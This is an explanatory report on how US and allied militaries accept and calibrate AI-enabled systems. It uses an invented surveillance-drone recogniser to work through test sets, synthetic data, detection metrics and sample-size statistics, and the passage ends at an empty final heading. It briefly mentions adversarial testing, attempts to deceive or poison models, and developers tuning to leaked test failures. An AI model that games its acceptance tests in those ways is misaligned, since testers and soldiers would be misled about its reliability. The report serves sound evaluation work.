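# Acceptance testing and calibration of military AI systems, and the trustworthiness of machine-generated data

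## What acceptance testing and calibration mean

Acceptance testing is any testing a buyer uses to decide whether a system meets its requirements before taking it over. Calibration makes a reading trustworthy, whether it comes from a pressure gauge or from a program that puts 80% on its own answer. Engineers developed both practices for equipment that people design part by part. Many newer military systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Computers now produce some of that data, as simulated images, generated text or labels that one model attaches for another to learn from. Whether the old tests still work on such systems depends on what the tests do and the assumptions behind them.

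### How a military buyer accepts equipment

In the United States, the main example here, a programme office starts with a concept of how troops will use the new system and breaks it down into written requirements for the whole system, its subsystems and its individual parts. In *Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, distinguished two kinds of check that follow. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it performs as intended. A radio could pass verification but fail validation because a soldier wearing gloves can't use it.

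The quality rules in the *FAR Overhaul*, a revision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs federal purchasing, generally make the contractor responsible for inspecting and testing goods before offering them to the government. The *Class Deviation*, a Department of Defense order, has required military contracting officers to use this text since February 2026. Government staff then make their own checks at the factory or on delivery. Contracts can reserve some tests for the government alone, such as firing trials of ammunition that need equipment few suppliers own. For commercial products, including off-the-shelf software bought by armed forces, the government must ordinarily rely on the contractor's existing quality system instead of its own inspection.

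Acceptance is a legal act by which the government takes ownership. The contracting officer is responsible for it and should reject goods that fall short of the contract. But a failed test does not always lead to rejection, even for a truck or a shell. The *FAR Overhaul* lets the officer accept seriously defective goods for reasons such as economy or urgency, after considering technical advice on whether the item is safe and will do its job. The government then gets a lower price or some other compensation.

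For goods made in quantity, inspectors usually test a sample. They have to do this with ammunition because the test destroys the round. They draw units at random from a lot (a batch made under the same conditions) and accept the lot if no more than a set number fail. Suppose the plan is to fire 20 rounds and allow no failures. A lot in which 10% of rounds are duds still passes about 12% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.12. A lot with only 1% duds fails about 18% of the time. The buyer therefore risks accepting a bad lot, and the maker risks having a good one rejected. A larger sample can reduce both risks if the number of failures allowed is adjusted to suit it.

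Long before mass production, the design goes through other kinds of tests. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sorts them by purpose. Contractors and the government both run developmental tests to get feedback on the design before initial production. The armed services' test centres do much of the government's share, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees it. In the Defense Science Board's terms, developmental testing is verification.

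Operational tests correspond to validation. Representative users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Each service has an independent organisation that runs these tests, overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post created in 1983. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a small first run, until initial operational testing is complete. The Director approves the test plan in writing beforehand and decides how many units the programme must buy for the test. Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also have in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria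 for judging it. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as the operational test.

The DoD instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires test articles to be made with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes intended for full production. It also requires trained operators to use them in the field against the threats they would meet in war. A separate manual covers systems that contain AI.

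The government runs live-fire tests to assess the damage a system can withstand or inflict. For survivability, the U.S. Code requires testers to fire munitions likely to appear in combat at the vehicle or aircraft while it carries its normal fuel and explosives, with user casualties as the main concern. For lethality, they fire the new munition at a target equipped for combat. The secretary of defense may waive these tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain to Congress how the department will evaluate the weapon instead.

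An acquisition official called the milestone decision authority, not the testers, decides whether to buy the weapon in quantity. By law, the secretary and the defence committees of Congress must receive the Director's report before that decision, but the report does not have to be favourable.

This oversight has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office lost two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office was back up to 45 posts in January 2026 and that its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a single year. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the department had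 cancelled them, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. Still, Military Times reported that in February 2026 the list held only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the department's faster "middle tier" route, and staff told GAO that they were covering weapons outside their background. GAO described this as a risk and did not report a confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website, which makes the risk harder for outsiders to judge.

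### What these tests take for granted

A test of one aircraft is evidence about the next only if both have the same design. The rules protect this assumption. DoD requires programmes to report major manufacturing changes that may affect performance, and an upgrade likely to significantly alter a vehicle's survivability requires new live-fire testing. The assumption is harder to maintain for software, even without machine learning. The Defense Science Board looked at Kessel Run, which writes software for the US Air Force's air operations centres and delivers new versions about once a week. Kessel Run's staff said that operational tests often measured the product against requirements that no longer matched what users needed.

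The tests also need a specification. Years can pass between the writing of requirements and the final operational test, and the Defense Science Board noted that adversaries improve in that time. Learned components are also hard to specify. Developers train them largely because nobody can write down what a vehicle looks like from every angle, in every light and behind every hedge. A specification can set a required success rate, but not the rule for getting each image right. The board still wanted requirements for such systems to be well defined, including a clear account of which decisions the machine may make.

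Sampling is also harder for a trained model than for shells. Twenty shells can represent a production lot because one process made them all, and they differ only by small variations in manufacture. Copies of the same version of a model on the same hardware are in effect the same unit, so testing a hundred of them adds almost nothing. The variation is in the scenes the model will meet, and testers can't draw a random sample of future battlefields. Physical equipment also tends to behave smoothly between test points, so a bridge that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will hold at 15. A learned component can succeed on two images and fail on a third that looks to a person like something in between.

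### Learned components and their data

As an invented example, suppose an army orders a small surveillance drone whose software must recognise one type of air-defence vehicle. The contract requires the software to find at least 90% of the air-defence vehicles that come into the camera's view, and to raise false alarms on at most 5% of other vehicles, such as lorries, tractors and tanks. An operator on the ground sees each alert and decides how to respond. The contract also states an operating envelope, the conditions in which the software is supposed to meet these requirements: daylight, clear air or light rain, heights of 300 to 1,000 metres, and temperate farmland.

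Each of these two percentages applies within its own group of vehicles, so the chance that a particular alert is right also depends on how common the air-defence vehicle is in the area. Suppose the drone passes over 10 air-defence vehicles and 1,000 others. A recogniser that only just meets the contract finds nine of the ten and also flags 50 of the others, so 50 of its 59 alerts are wrong.

The recogniser contains a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer feeds it a set of images, the training set, together with the correct answers, and a procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The developer keeps back other images, the validation set, to compare versions of the network and to choose the threshold, the score above which the recogniser raises an alert. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed vehicles.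 Because the developer picks the version and threshold that did best on the validation images, the results on those images probably somewhat overstate how well the recogniser performs. Validation in this sense has little to do with validation of a weapon by its users.

The buyer therefore needs an independent test set, meaning examples that are kept from the developer and used only to judge the finished system. Computer vision researchers have long worked this way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the organisers of the PASCAL and ImageNet competitions withheld the answers to the test images and scored all entries on their own server.

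Every such score depends on ground truth, which is the correct answer for each example, established independently of the system being tested. For the drone, the best ground truth would come from an exercise in which a team on the ground logs the type and position of every vehicle. An analyst's opinion of the same blurred image is less reliable, because whatever hides the vehicle from the recogniser may also hide it from the analyst.

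A system that scores well in testing can also perform worse in use because snow falls, the enemy changes its camouflage, or the army fits a cheaper camera. Each of these causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee held that performance figures from training are not valid for operations unless the data represent the conditions of deployment. It distinguished soundness (each example is a legitimate input) from completeness (the examples cover all the inputs that might arise), and judged completeness distinctly harder to manage. The usual remedy for a shift is to retrain on new data, but this produces a new version that someone has to evaluate again. Systems that continue learning in service are even harder to evaluate because they keep changing.

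Machine-generated data can help with completeness. Real pictures of a hostile air-defence vehicle are scarce, and pictures of it in every season and posture may not exist. One remedy is simulated data, which is computed from a physical or graphical model of a scene and sensor. A developer might build a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle and compute how it would look to the drone's camera from 800 metres. The developer knows the correct answer, having placed the vehicle in the scene, and an engineer can inspect the assumptions about paint, light and lens. The weakness of simulated data is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance on simulated data and on real data.

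Generated data comes instead from a generative AI model, such as an image model prompted for the same vehicle in snow. It can look more natural than a simulation, but the model works from patterns in its training data and has no blueprint of the vehicle. It may add a wheel or omit a launch tube, so the picture may no longer match its label. With machine labels, the picture is real and a model supplies only the label, doing in minutes what would take analysts weeks. The recogniser may learn the labelling model's mistakes and, if the same model also labelled the test set, be scored as correct for repeating them. The National Academies committee described adding simulated data as a common way to fill gaps in a data set, and warned that finding the gaps can itself be incredibly challenging.

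### Three meanings of calibration

To an instrument engineer, calibration means comparing a device with a reference standard and recording the difference. A technician points the drone's thermal camera at a heated plate of known temperature and notes how far the reading is off. A laboratory checks the thermometer used to measure the plate against a better one, and so on up to a national standards institute. Each comparison is recorded with a date and a stated uncertainty. This documented chain lets a buyer trust a reading without knowing who took it. It covers the camera but not the network's interpretation of its images.

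Confidence calibration means matching the probabilities a network outputs to how often it is right. If a recogniser is well calibrated, about 80% of the vehicles it rates as 80% likely to be air-defence vehicles should be air-defence vehicles. Developers adjust the probabilities using a calibration set, a collection of examples with known answers. No standards institute keeps a reference for this. The match holds for a particular mix of vehicles and conditions. If the drone moves to a district where air-defence vehicles are rarer, the same 80% will probably be too high. A well-calibrated recogniser can also be useless. If one vehicle in a hundred is the air-defence type, a program that assigns 1% to every vehicle is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones are air-defence vehicles.

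An operator's reliance on a system is also called calibrated when it matches the system's record, so that the operator acts on the output where it tends to be right and checks further where it tends to be wrong. According to the National Academies, aircrews grew comfortable with cockpit systems mainly through extensive testing and user feedback, and long operational use helped to show how the equipment fails. The drone's operator likewise has to learn where the recogniser does badly, for instance on vehicles under netting. In the example above, an operator who acts on all 59 alerts will be wrong 50 times, while one who ignores the alerts because so many are false will miss the nine vehicles the recogniser found.

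## How an acceptance test for a learned component is built

The contract for the surveillance drone sets two percentages and an operating envelope. To turn these into an acceptance test, testers must decide what counts as a success and collect images the developer has never seen. They then test the recogniser on its own, inside the drone, and with the soldiers who will use it.

In the United States, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of systems that contain AI. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the department (now also called the Department of War), showed no changes to the manual in July 2026. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as the drone's recogniser does. It excludes generative AI, such as a language model that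 drafts intelligence summaries, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The exclusion lasts until test procedures for them mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate advice to government teams running the earlier developmental tests. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also publishes test frameworks covering the model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and operational testing. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the CDAO provides central guidance on responsible AI, and the armed services and defence agencies are responsible for carrying it out. The office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025.

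### Defining the operating envelope

Nobody can write down a rule for recognising an air-defence vehicle, so the envelope, the measures and the test images must together serve as the recogniser's specification.

For an aircraft, engineers can state the envelope as ranges of altitude, speed and weather, and they can use physics to predict where performance may change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, no comparable theory predicts where most learned components will fail, and the failures may be scattered through the middle of the envelope instead of along its edges. Testers therefore have to divide up the space inside the limits as well as state them.

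Suppose they divide the drone's envelope by light (morning, midday or evening), rain (none or light), height (three bands), background (open field, hedge, woodland edge or farmyard) and camouflage netting (on or off). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods listed in the manual, can reduce the number. A well-chosen set of 12 combinations includes every pair of conditions, such as evening light with netting. But it can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as netting in evening light at a woodland edge. The CDAO's framework for operational testing acknowledges that limits on time, money and expertise rule out complete coverage.

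The requirements also need to cover what happens outside the envelope. Test plans under the manual must account for conditions that could push a system past its expected limits. If the drone flies into fog, the recogniser will keep producing scores unless someone has designed it to stop. The army has to decide in advance whether the recogniser should warn the operator, shut down or carry on.

### Choosing measures and thresholds

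The test relies mainly on three measures. Recall is the share of target vehicles that the recogniser finds, which was 90% in the earlier example. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, which was 9 out of 59, or about 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that set off an alert, which was 5%.

The manual requires test strategies to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, as well as others suited to the mission. It does not define a false-alarm rate, so a contract that uses the term needs its own definition. Engineers sometimes mean false alarms per hour of flight or per square kilometre, and a recogniser that looks good by one measure can look bad by another.

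Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of performance when targets are rare. The drone's recogniser classified 959 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99%.

Precision can mislead too if the test has a different mix of vehicles from the field. In a test with 500 air-defence vehicles and 500 others, the same recogniser would raise 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones. Its precision would be about 95% instead of 15%, although nothing about it had changed. Testers can avoid this by measuring recall (*r*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*) and then calculating precision for the share of target vehicles expected in the field (*p*):

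precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A buyer can use the same formula to work backwards from what the operator needs. Suppose the army wants at least half of all alerts to be correct in an area with 100 other vehicles for every air-defence vehicle. With a recall of 90%, the false-alarm rate can then be no higher than 0.9%. The drone contract allows 5%, more than five times that limit.

The contract also has to define what counts as one detection and one false alarm. Suppose a vehicle stays in view for 200 video frames and the recogniser detects it in only one. The recogniser will pass if an alert in any frame counts as finding the vehicle, but it will fail badly if every frame is scored separately. Likewise, a tractor mistaken for a target in 200 frames could count as one false alarm or 200.

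An overall percentage can hide poor performance in particular conditions. If 80% of the test vehicles stand in the open and the recogniser finds 97% of those, it needs to find only 62% of the ones beside woodland to reach 90% overall. An enemy who learned of this weakness would park beside woodland. According to the guidebook, systems with learned components typically need separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, and improving the average can make the worst cases worse. The drone contract could add a minimum recall of, say, 80% against every background, though testing each extra minimum requires its own sample of vehicles.

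### Building and withholding the test set

The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset. Its term "synthetic data" covers examples that the report's earlier terms would class as simulated or generated.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model; never for judging operational performance | Developer, with access for testers | Real data, synthetic data or both |
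| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Developer, with access for testers | Examples from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Assessing the model once training is complete | Developer and testers | Possibly examples from the same population again |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance, including in unfamiliar conditions | Testers only | Real data, synthetic data or both, with no example from the other three sets |

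The shared test set lets the developer and the government check that they get the same result from the same model. It is weaker evidence for acceptance than the independent set because the developer can see the images and may adjust the model to suit them. The test organisations withhold the independent set's images from the developer. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

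The training and test sets can overlap even when no image appears in both. Two frames taken a second apart in the same video show almost the same scene, so a network that has memorised the first will probably get the second right. For the drone, it would be safer to assign each flight, site and individual vehicle entirely to one set.

The manual suggests two measures of whether the test data are adequate. The first is how similar the test set is to the training set. If they are nearly identical, the component may score well because it has memorised the training data. If the test images show a desert, a low score is little evidence of how the component would perform on temperate farmland. The second measure compares the combinations of features in the test set with those in the real operating environment. A test set might include many images of rain and many of hedges, but none of a vehicle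 beside a hedge in the rain. The manual gives no minimum value for either measure, so each programme has to set and defend its own.

Even a perfectly representative test set can be unsuitable if it contains too few rare cases. A random sample of 1,010 vehicles from the drone's area would include only about 10 of the air-defence type, too few to learn much about recall. The guidebook makes the related point that matching the statistics of the field is insufficient, and may even be counterproductive, in data for systems that must handle very rare events. Testers would therefore include far more air-defence vehicles and then use the formula above to calculate precision for the real mix. They would also add unfamiliar cases, such as decoys, damaged vehicles and images taken through a dirty lens.

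Synthetic images can help fill such a set, and the manual does not limit their share. Test plans must clearly identify which data are real and which are synthetic. This matters because a contractor could use the same simulator to make both the training and test images, and a network might then pass by recognising quirks of the simulator. Separate scores for real and synthetic images would reveal a large difference in performance. The simulator also needs accreditation for this use.

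Developers do not see the independent test set, but programme managers must give the test organisations access to the training data, the records describing those data and the model's technical specifications. Testers need the training images to check for overlap with the test set and to measure how similar the two sets are. If the network misses a netted vehicle, they can also check whether its training images included any, which would help explain the miss.

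### Testing the model alone

The manual requires testing the model inside the full system, but testing it by itself is optional. Testing the model by itself first is still sensible because a computer can run thousands of stored images through the recogniser without anyone launching a drone.

Testers compare the result with the developer's own figures. If recall falls from 96% on the developer's images to 81% on the independent set, the network has probably learned peculiarities of its training data. Testers can look for these with methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. For example, the recogniser might respond to churned mud because most of the training photographs of air-defence vehicles came from one muddy exercise area. It would then succeed on images from that area and fail on images of vehicles on a paved road. The guidebook recommends diagnostic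 equipment because testers can extend a result to new conditions with more confidence if they know that the system got its answers for the right reasons.

A network's sensitivity to small changes in an image also makes its failures hard to reproduce. Two passes over the same parked vehicle never produce exactly the same pixels, so a tester who sees the recogniser miss the vehicle once may not be able to repeat the failure. Recording the exact images that reach the network at least lets engineers replay it.

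According to the guidebook, conventional test design tends to overestimate how predictable a learned component is, because it assumes that performance changes smoothly between test points. The guidebook suggests adding an adversarial search, in which each result guides the next test. For example, software might start with a simulated vehicle that the recogniser identifies correctly, try small changes such as lowering the sun or turning the vehicle, and keep whichever change reduces the score most, repeating this until the recogniser misses the vehicle. Existing tools for this search assume that an accredited simulation is available.

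Such a search can reveal serious faults, but it can't measure how common they are, because the number found depends partly on how hard the testers looked. Testers still need the independent test set to estimate the ordinary error rate. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on a network's worst errors, for example that no change in brightness within a stated range will alter its answer for a particular image. Such a proof covers only the changes it specifies.

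Two networks trained on the same images may not be interchangeable in the way that two shells made from the same drawings should be. Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the images in a random order, so both networks might find 90% of the vehicles and yet miss different ones. Test planning under the manual has to account for this variation. In practice the buyer is accepting one particular file of numbers, and the test report should identify that file by a digital fingerprint. Training several networks in the same way helps show how much they vary. If their recall ranges from 84% to 93%, the army should be wary of assuming that the next retrained version will match the one it accepted.

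### Testing inside the drone and with its operators

The network that runs on a drone may differ slightly from the one that passed in the laboratory. Developers often train on powerful computers, but the drone has a small processor and a limited battery, so engineers may shrink the network by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of its connections. A vehicle that scored 0.702 before this compression, against an alert threshold of 0.700, might now score 0.698 and no longer trigger an alert. The manual calls for testers to consider the effects of compression and of converting a model for different hardware.

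One suitable method is differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreements as possible faults. Testers would run the same images through the original and compressed networks and examine every vehicle on which they disagree. Comparing total detections would not be enough, since the compressed version might detect ten more easy vehicles but miss ten under netting that the original found. The acceptance test itself should run the compressed version on the drone's own processor.

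Next, engineers connect the recogniser to the rest of the drone in stages. The guidebook describes a possible sequence that starts with a purely digital simulation, adds real hardware to it, and then moves to a prototype and pre-production equipment. Each stage brings in faults that stored images can't show, such as vibration, late data or a camera pointing slightly off target. The simulation has to reproduce the timing of sensors and computers as well as the look of the scene, because a recogniser that needs two seconds per image could do well on stored images and still miss vehicles as the drone flies past.

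Failures in the recogniser and the radio link compound. If the recogniser finds 90% of the air-defence vehicles and the link delivers 95% of its alerts in time, the operator gets timely warning of about 86% of the vehicles, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. The army therefore has to state whether the 90% requirement applies to the recogniser or to the alerts that reach the ground.

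An enemy will also try to make the system fail. Live-fire testing under the manual must cover attempts to deceive a model and corrupt its data, as well as the physical damage such tests traditionally examine. Tests of the drone could include painted patterns or decoys designed by people who know how the recogniser works.

In the last tests, users operate the system. Testers have to assess the workload, the controls, the instructions and whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its envelope. They also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and respond in time to prevent harm. If an operator takes 30 seconds to check an alert, the 59 alerts in the earlier example would take about half an hour, nearly all of it on false alarms. A recogniser could therefore satisfy its contract and still leave the operator too busy for other tasks.

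These trials need typical soldiers under realistic pressure, because engineers who know how the recogniser behaves would probably spot its mistakes too easily. The guidebook advises measuring how people and machines work together when the people are under heavy workload or stress, and notes that the contract may have to provide for this. If the drone could attack vehicles by itself, DoD Directive 3000.09 would also require reviews by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The second review checks that the testing was adequate and complete.

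### Writing the test into a contract

The criteria must be in the contract before work begins, because they affect the price and the evidence the developer must keep. A usable criterion for the drone might require the delivered version, running on the drone's own processor, to find at least 90% of the air-defence vehicles in a government-held test set and at least 80% of those against each background. It might also allow false alarms on no more than 0.9% of other vehicles, counting one result per vehicle per pass. The contract would also have to state how many attempts the developer gets and whether each retest uses fresh images, because a developer who learns which images caused a failure can train on similar ones.

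Test organisations help the programme manager decide what access to buy. The manual's list includes the training and validation data, the model's structure and trained parameters, and the training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results. Contractors may object, especially over synthetic data, which they may consider valuable intellectual property. If they withhold it, the government may need longer and more extensive tests. The guidebook suggests that, in some cases, officials ask for bids with different levels of data sharing so they can weigh the price of access against the testing it would save.

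It is less clear how well official policy supports this work. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI targeting system through the planning phase of the US software acquisition pathway, the Defense Department's main route for buying software. They did the same for a flight-planning program with no learned component, as a comparison. They judged whether official documents gave a programme office explicit, partial or no guidance on five concerns. For the targeting system, they found explicit guidance only on testing and partial guidance on the other four: data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

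Even the good result for testing depended on the CDAO's supplementary guidance. The pathway's core instructions contained much less on how to set acceptance criteria for a system whose performance varies with conditions. An office that overlooked the CDAO documents might use tests designed for ordinary software. Lugo and Davis also found no clear requirement for plans to specify the origin of the training data, the quality of the labels, or the data and model version behind each release. Investigators might therefore be unable to tell whether a bad targeting recommendation came from faulty code, corrupted data or a compromised model. The core instructions also set no clear triggers for retraining or reapproving a model.

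These findings come from one analyst's coding of documents and do not show how programmes behaved. The list of documents also leaves out DoD Manual 5000.101, although the manual was in force and applies to the software pathway. The manual fills some of the gaps by requiring programmes to document their datasets, record changes in data and model versions, and set criteria for renewed testing after fielding. But it sets no minimum quality for labels and no common threshold for retraining, so much still depends on what each office puts in its contract. Lugo and Davis point to a 2025 White House memorandum on federal AI purchases as one source of contract terms. The memorandum supports test data that the agency controls and that represent conditions in use, continued testing after the award, and performance standards that each new version must meet before deployment.

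Britain and NATO have made commitments similar to the American ones. The British defence ministry's 2022 principles for AI require systems to perform within acceptable limits, with regular testing as they evolve or move to new settings. In 2024 the ministry issued a directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, in wording close to the American manual's definition of "reliable". The strategy relies on NATO or national procedures for certification, so an ally buying the drone would still need its own detailed rules, such as who holds the test images.

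## How many trials an acceptance decision needs

The example contract requires the recogniser to find at least 90% of the air-defence vehicles in a government-held test set. If the set contains 30 of them, the recogniser must find at least 27 to pass. A recogniser that would find only 80% in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of passing. A required score therefore means little unless the contract also states how many vehicles the test includes and how much risk of a lucky pass the army will accept.

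### Passing without a failure

The simplest test allows no misses. Let *R* be the recall the army requires. If the recogniser's true recall is exactly *R*, and each vehicle is a separate trial with the same chance of success, the chance of finding all *n* vehicles is *R*ⁿ. A worse recogniser has a smaller chance. The army decides on *a*, the largest chance it will tolerate of passing a recogniser that falls short, and then picks *n* so that

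*R*ⁿ ≤ *a*, which means *n* ≥ ln *a* / ln *R*.

Setting *a* at 5% gives what testers call 95% confidence. At that level, the recogniser must find 29 vehicles in a row to support a recall of 90%, 299 for 99%, and 2,995 for 99.9%. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate. The same rule applies to false alarms, so to support a rate of at most 0.9%, the recogniser must process 332 other vehicles without an alert.

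The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a recogniser that passed is good. That chance also depends on how likely the recogniser was to be good before the test.

For equipment that runs continuously, testers measure operating time instead of counting trials. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, undated guidance from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, this is equivalent to an average of 62.5 hours between failures. To demonstrate that average with 95% confidence, testers need about 187 hours of operation without a failure, again roughly three times the required average.

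### The buyer's risk and the producer's risk

A test that allows no misses is short, but it often rejects good systems. A recogniser with a true recall of 95%, well above the requirement, has only a 23% chance of finding 29 vehicles in a row. The chance of rejecting a good system is called the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the buyer's (or consumer's) risk.

Testers can lower the producer's risk by allowing some misses and adding vehicles to compensate. If they allow up to *c* misses, the chance that a recogniser with recall *R* passes is the sum, from *i* = 0 to *c*, of

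C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *R*)ⁱ *R*ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* vehicles it misses. Each plan below keeps the buyer's risk at or under 5% for a required recall of 90%.

| Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance of rejecting a recogniser with 95% recall | Chance of rejecting one with 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 77% | 59% |
| 1 | 46 | 68% | 40% |
| 2 | 61 | 59% | 28% |
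| 5 | 103 | 41% | 9% |

A developer facing the 103-vehicle test would be wise to aim for 97%, because a recogniser only a little better than the requirement will often fail. DOT&E shows the same pattern in a vehicle test with a 10% buyer's risk. A test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer's risk of 58%, while one that allows five takes 18,550 miles and still has a producer's risk of 32%.

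DOT&E has no default for either risk and expects each programme to justify its own. Roltsch (2025) reports in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* that testers often set both at about 20% to save money. At that level, a recogniser could pass the test for the 90% requirement by finding 16 vehicles in a row, but one in five recognisers with a true recall of 90% or slightly less would also pass. Reducing both risks to zero would require an infinitely long test, according to SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a defence reliability manual.

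### Stopping early

In a sequential test, testers check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough to accept or reject the system. Suppose the army wants to distinguish a recogniser with 97% recall from one with 90%, with a 5% buyer's risk and a 10% producer's risk. Testers track the probability of the results so far if recall is 97%, divided by their probability if recall is 90%. Each vehicle found multiplies this ratio by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and each miss multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. Testers accept the recogniser if the ratio reaches 18 (0.90/0.05) and reject it if the ratio falls to about 0.105 (0.10/0.95).

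A recogniser that misses nothing passes after 39 vehicles, and each miss adds about 16 to that number. On average the test takes roughly 70 vehicles if the true recall is 97% and just under 50 if it is 90%, compared with 103 for the fixed test with similar risks. An unlucky run can last longer than the fixed test, so the contract needs to cap the test's length. For IT systems, Roltsch compared a conventional test with four alternatives, including a sequential one, and found that the alternatives cut test time by 40% to 60%.

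Testers can't get this saving by stopping a fixed test when they like the result. If the developer may restart the count after every miss, a recogniser with a true recall of 90% will eventually find 29 vehicles in a row, on average after about 200 attempts, and even a much worse one would pass given enough attempts.

Some newer methods let testers stop at any time and choose each case based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on failures at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the model met its threshold everywhere. If the model does meet it, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units. In the paper's experiments, auditors sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. However, finding no failure is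 good evidence that the model is robust only if the auditor was capable of finding one.

Early stopping doesn't always reduce the number of trials. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) examines a rule for deciding when repeated sampling has established an AI agent's most common answer. At 95% confidence, the rule can't end sampling before the 53rd sample, even if every answer is identical. The evaluation was limited to 20 samples per question, so the rule never took effect.

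### Why frames are not trials

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but frames from the same video often aren't. Suppose the drone makes 30 passes over air-defence vehicles and records 100 frames during each pass, and the developer reports 3,000 test images. If netting hides the vehicle in one frame, it probably hides it in the next as well.

Statisticians measure this with the within-pass correlation, *r*. It is 0 if two frames from the same pass are no more alike in outcome than frames from different passes, and 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. With *m* frames per pass, the uncertainty of the average (its variance) is larger than for independent frames by a factor called the design effect:

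1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

For *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 98 independent ones. If the recogniser succeeds on 95% of the frames, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. Accounting for the design effect widens the margin to about 4.3 points, which puts the lower end of the interval at about 90.7%, just above the 90% requirement.

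A faster camera would add little information. With 1,000 frames per pass, the developer could report 30,000 images, but they would be equivalent to just under 100 independent ones, and no frame rate could raise that figure above 100. Doubling the number of passes would double the information. The example contract avoids much of this problem by counting one result per vehicle per pass, though 30 passes over the same three vehicles would still be much weaker evidence than passes over 30 different ones.

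Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor as a trial, instead of each camera or lidar sample. They acknowledge that successive decisions may still be linked, so the trials are only approximately independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can significantly change a reliability assessment. Some methods allow for correlated outcomes, including the one in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

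Clustering can also create the appearance of progress. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 times self-driving cars left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and once Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. They could still distinguish the declines at two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, from zero.

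### Rare targets and separate conditions

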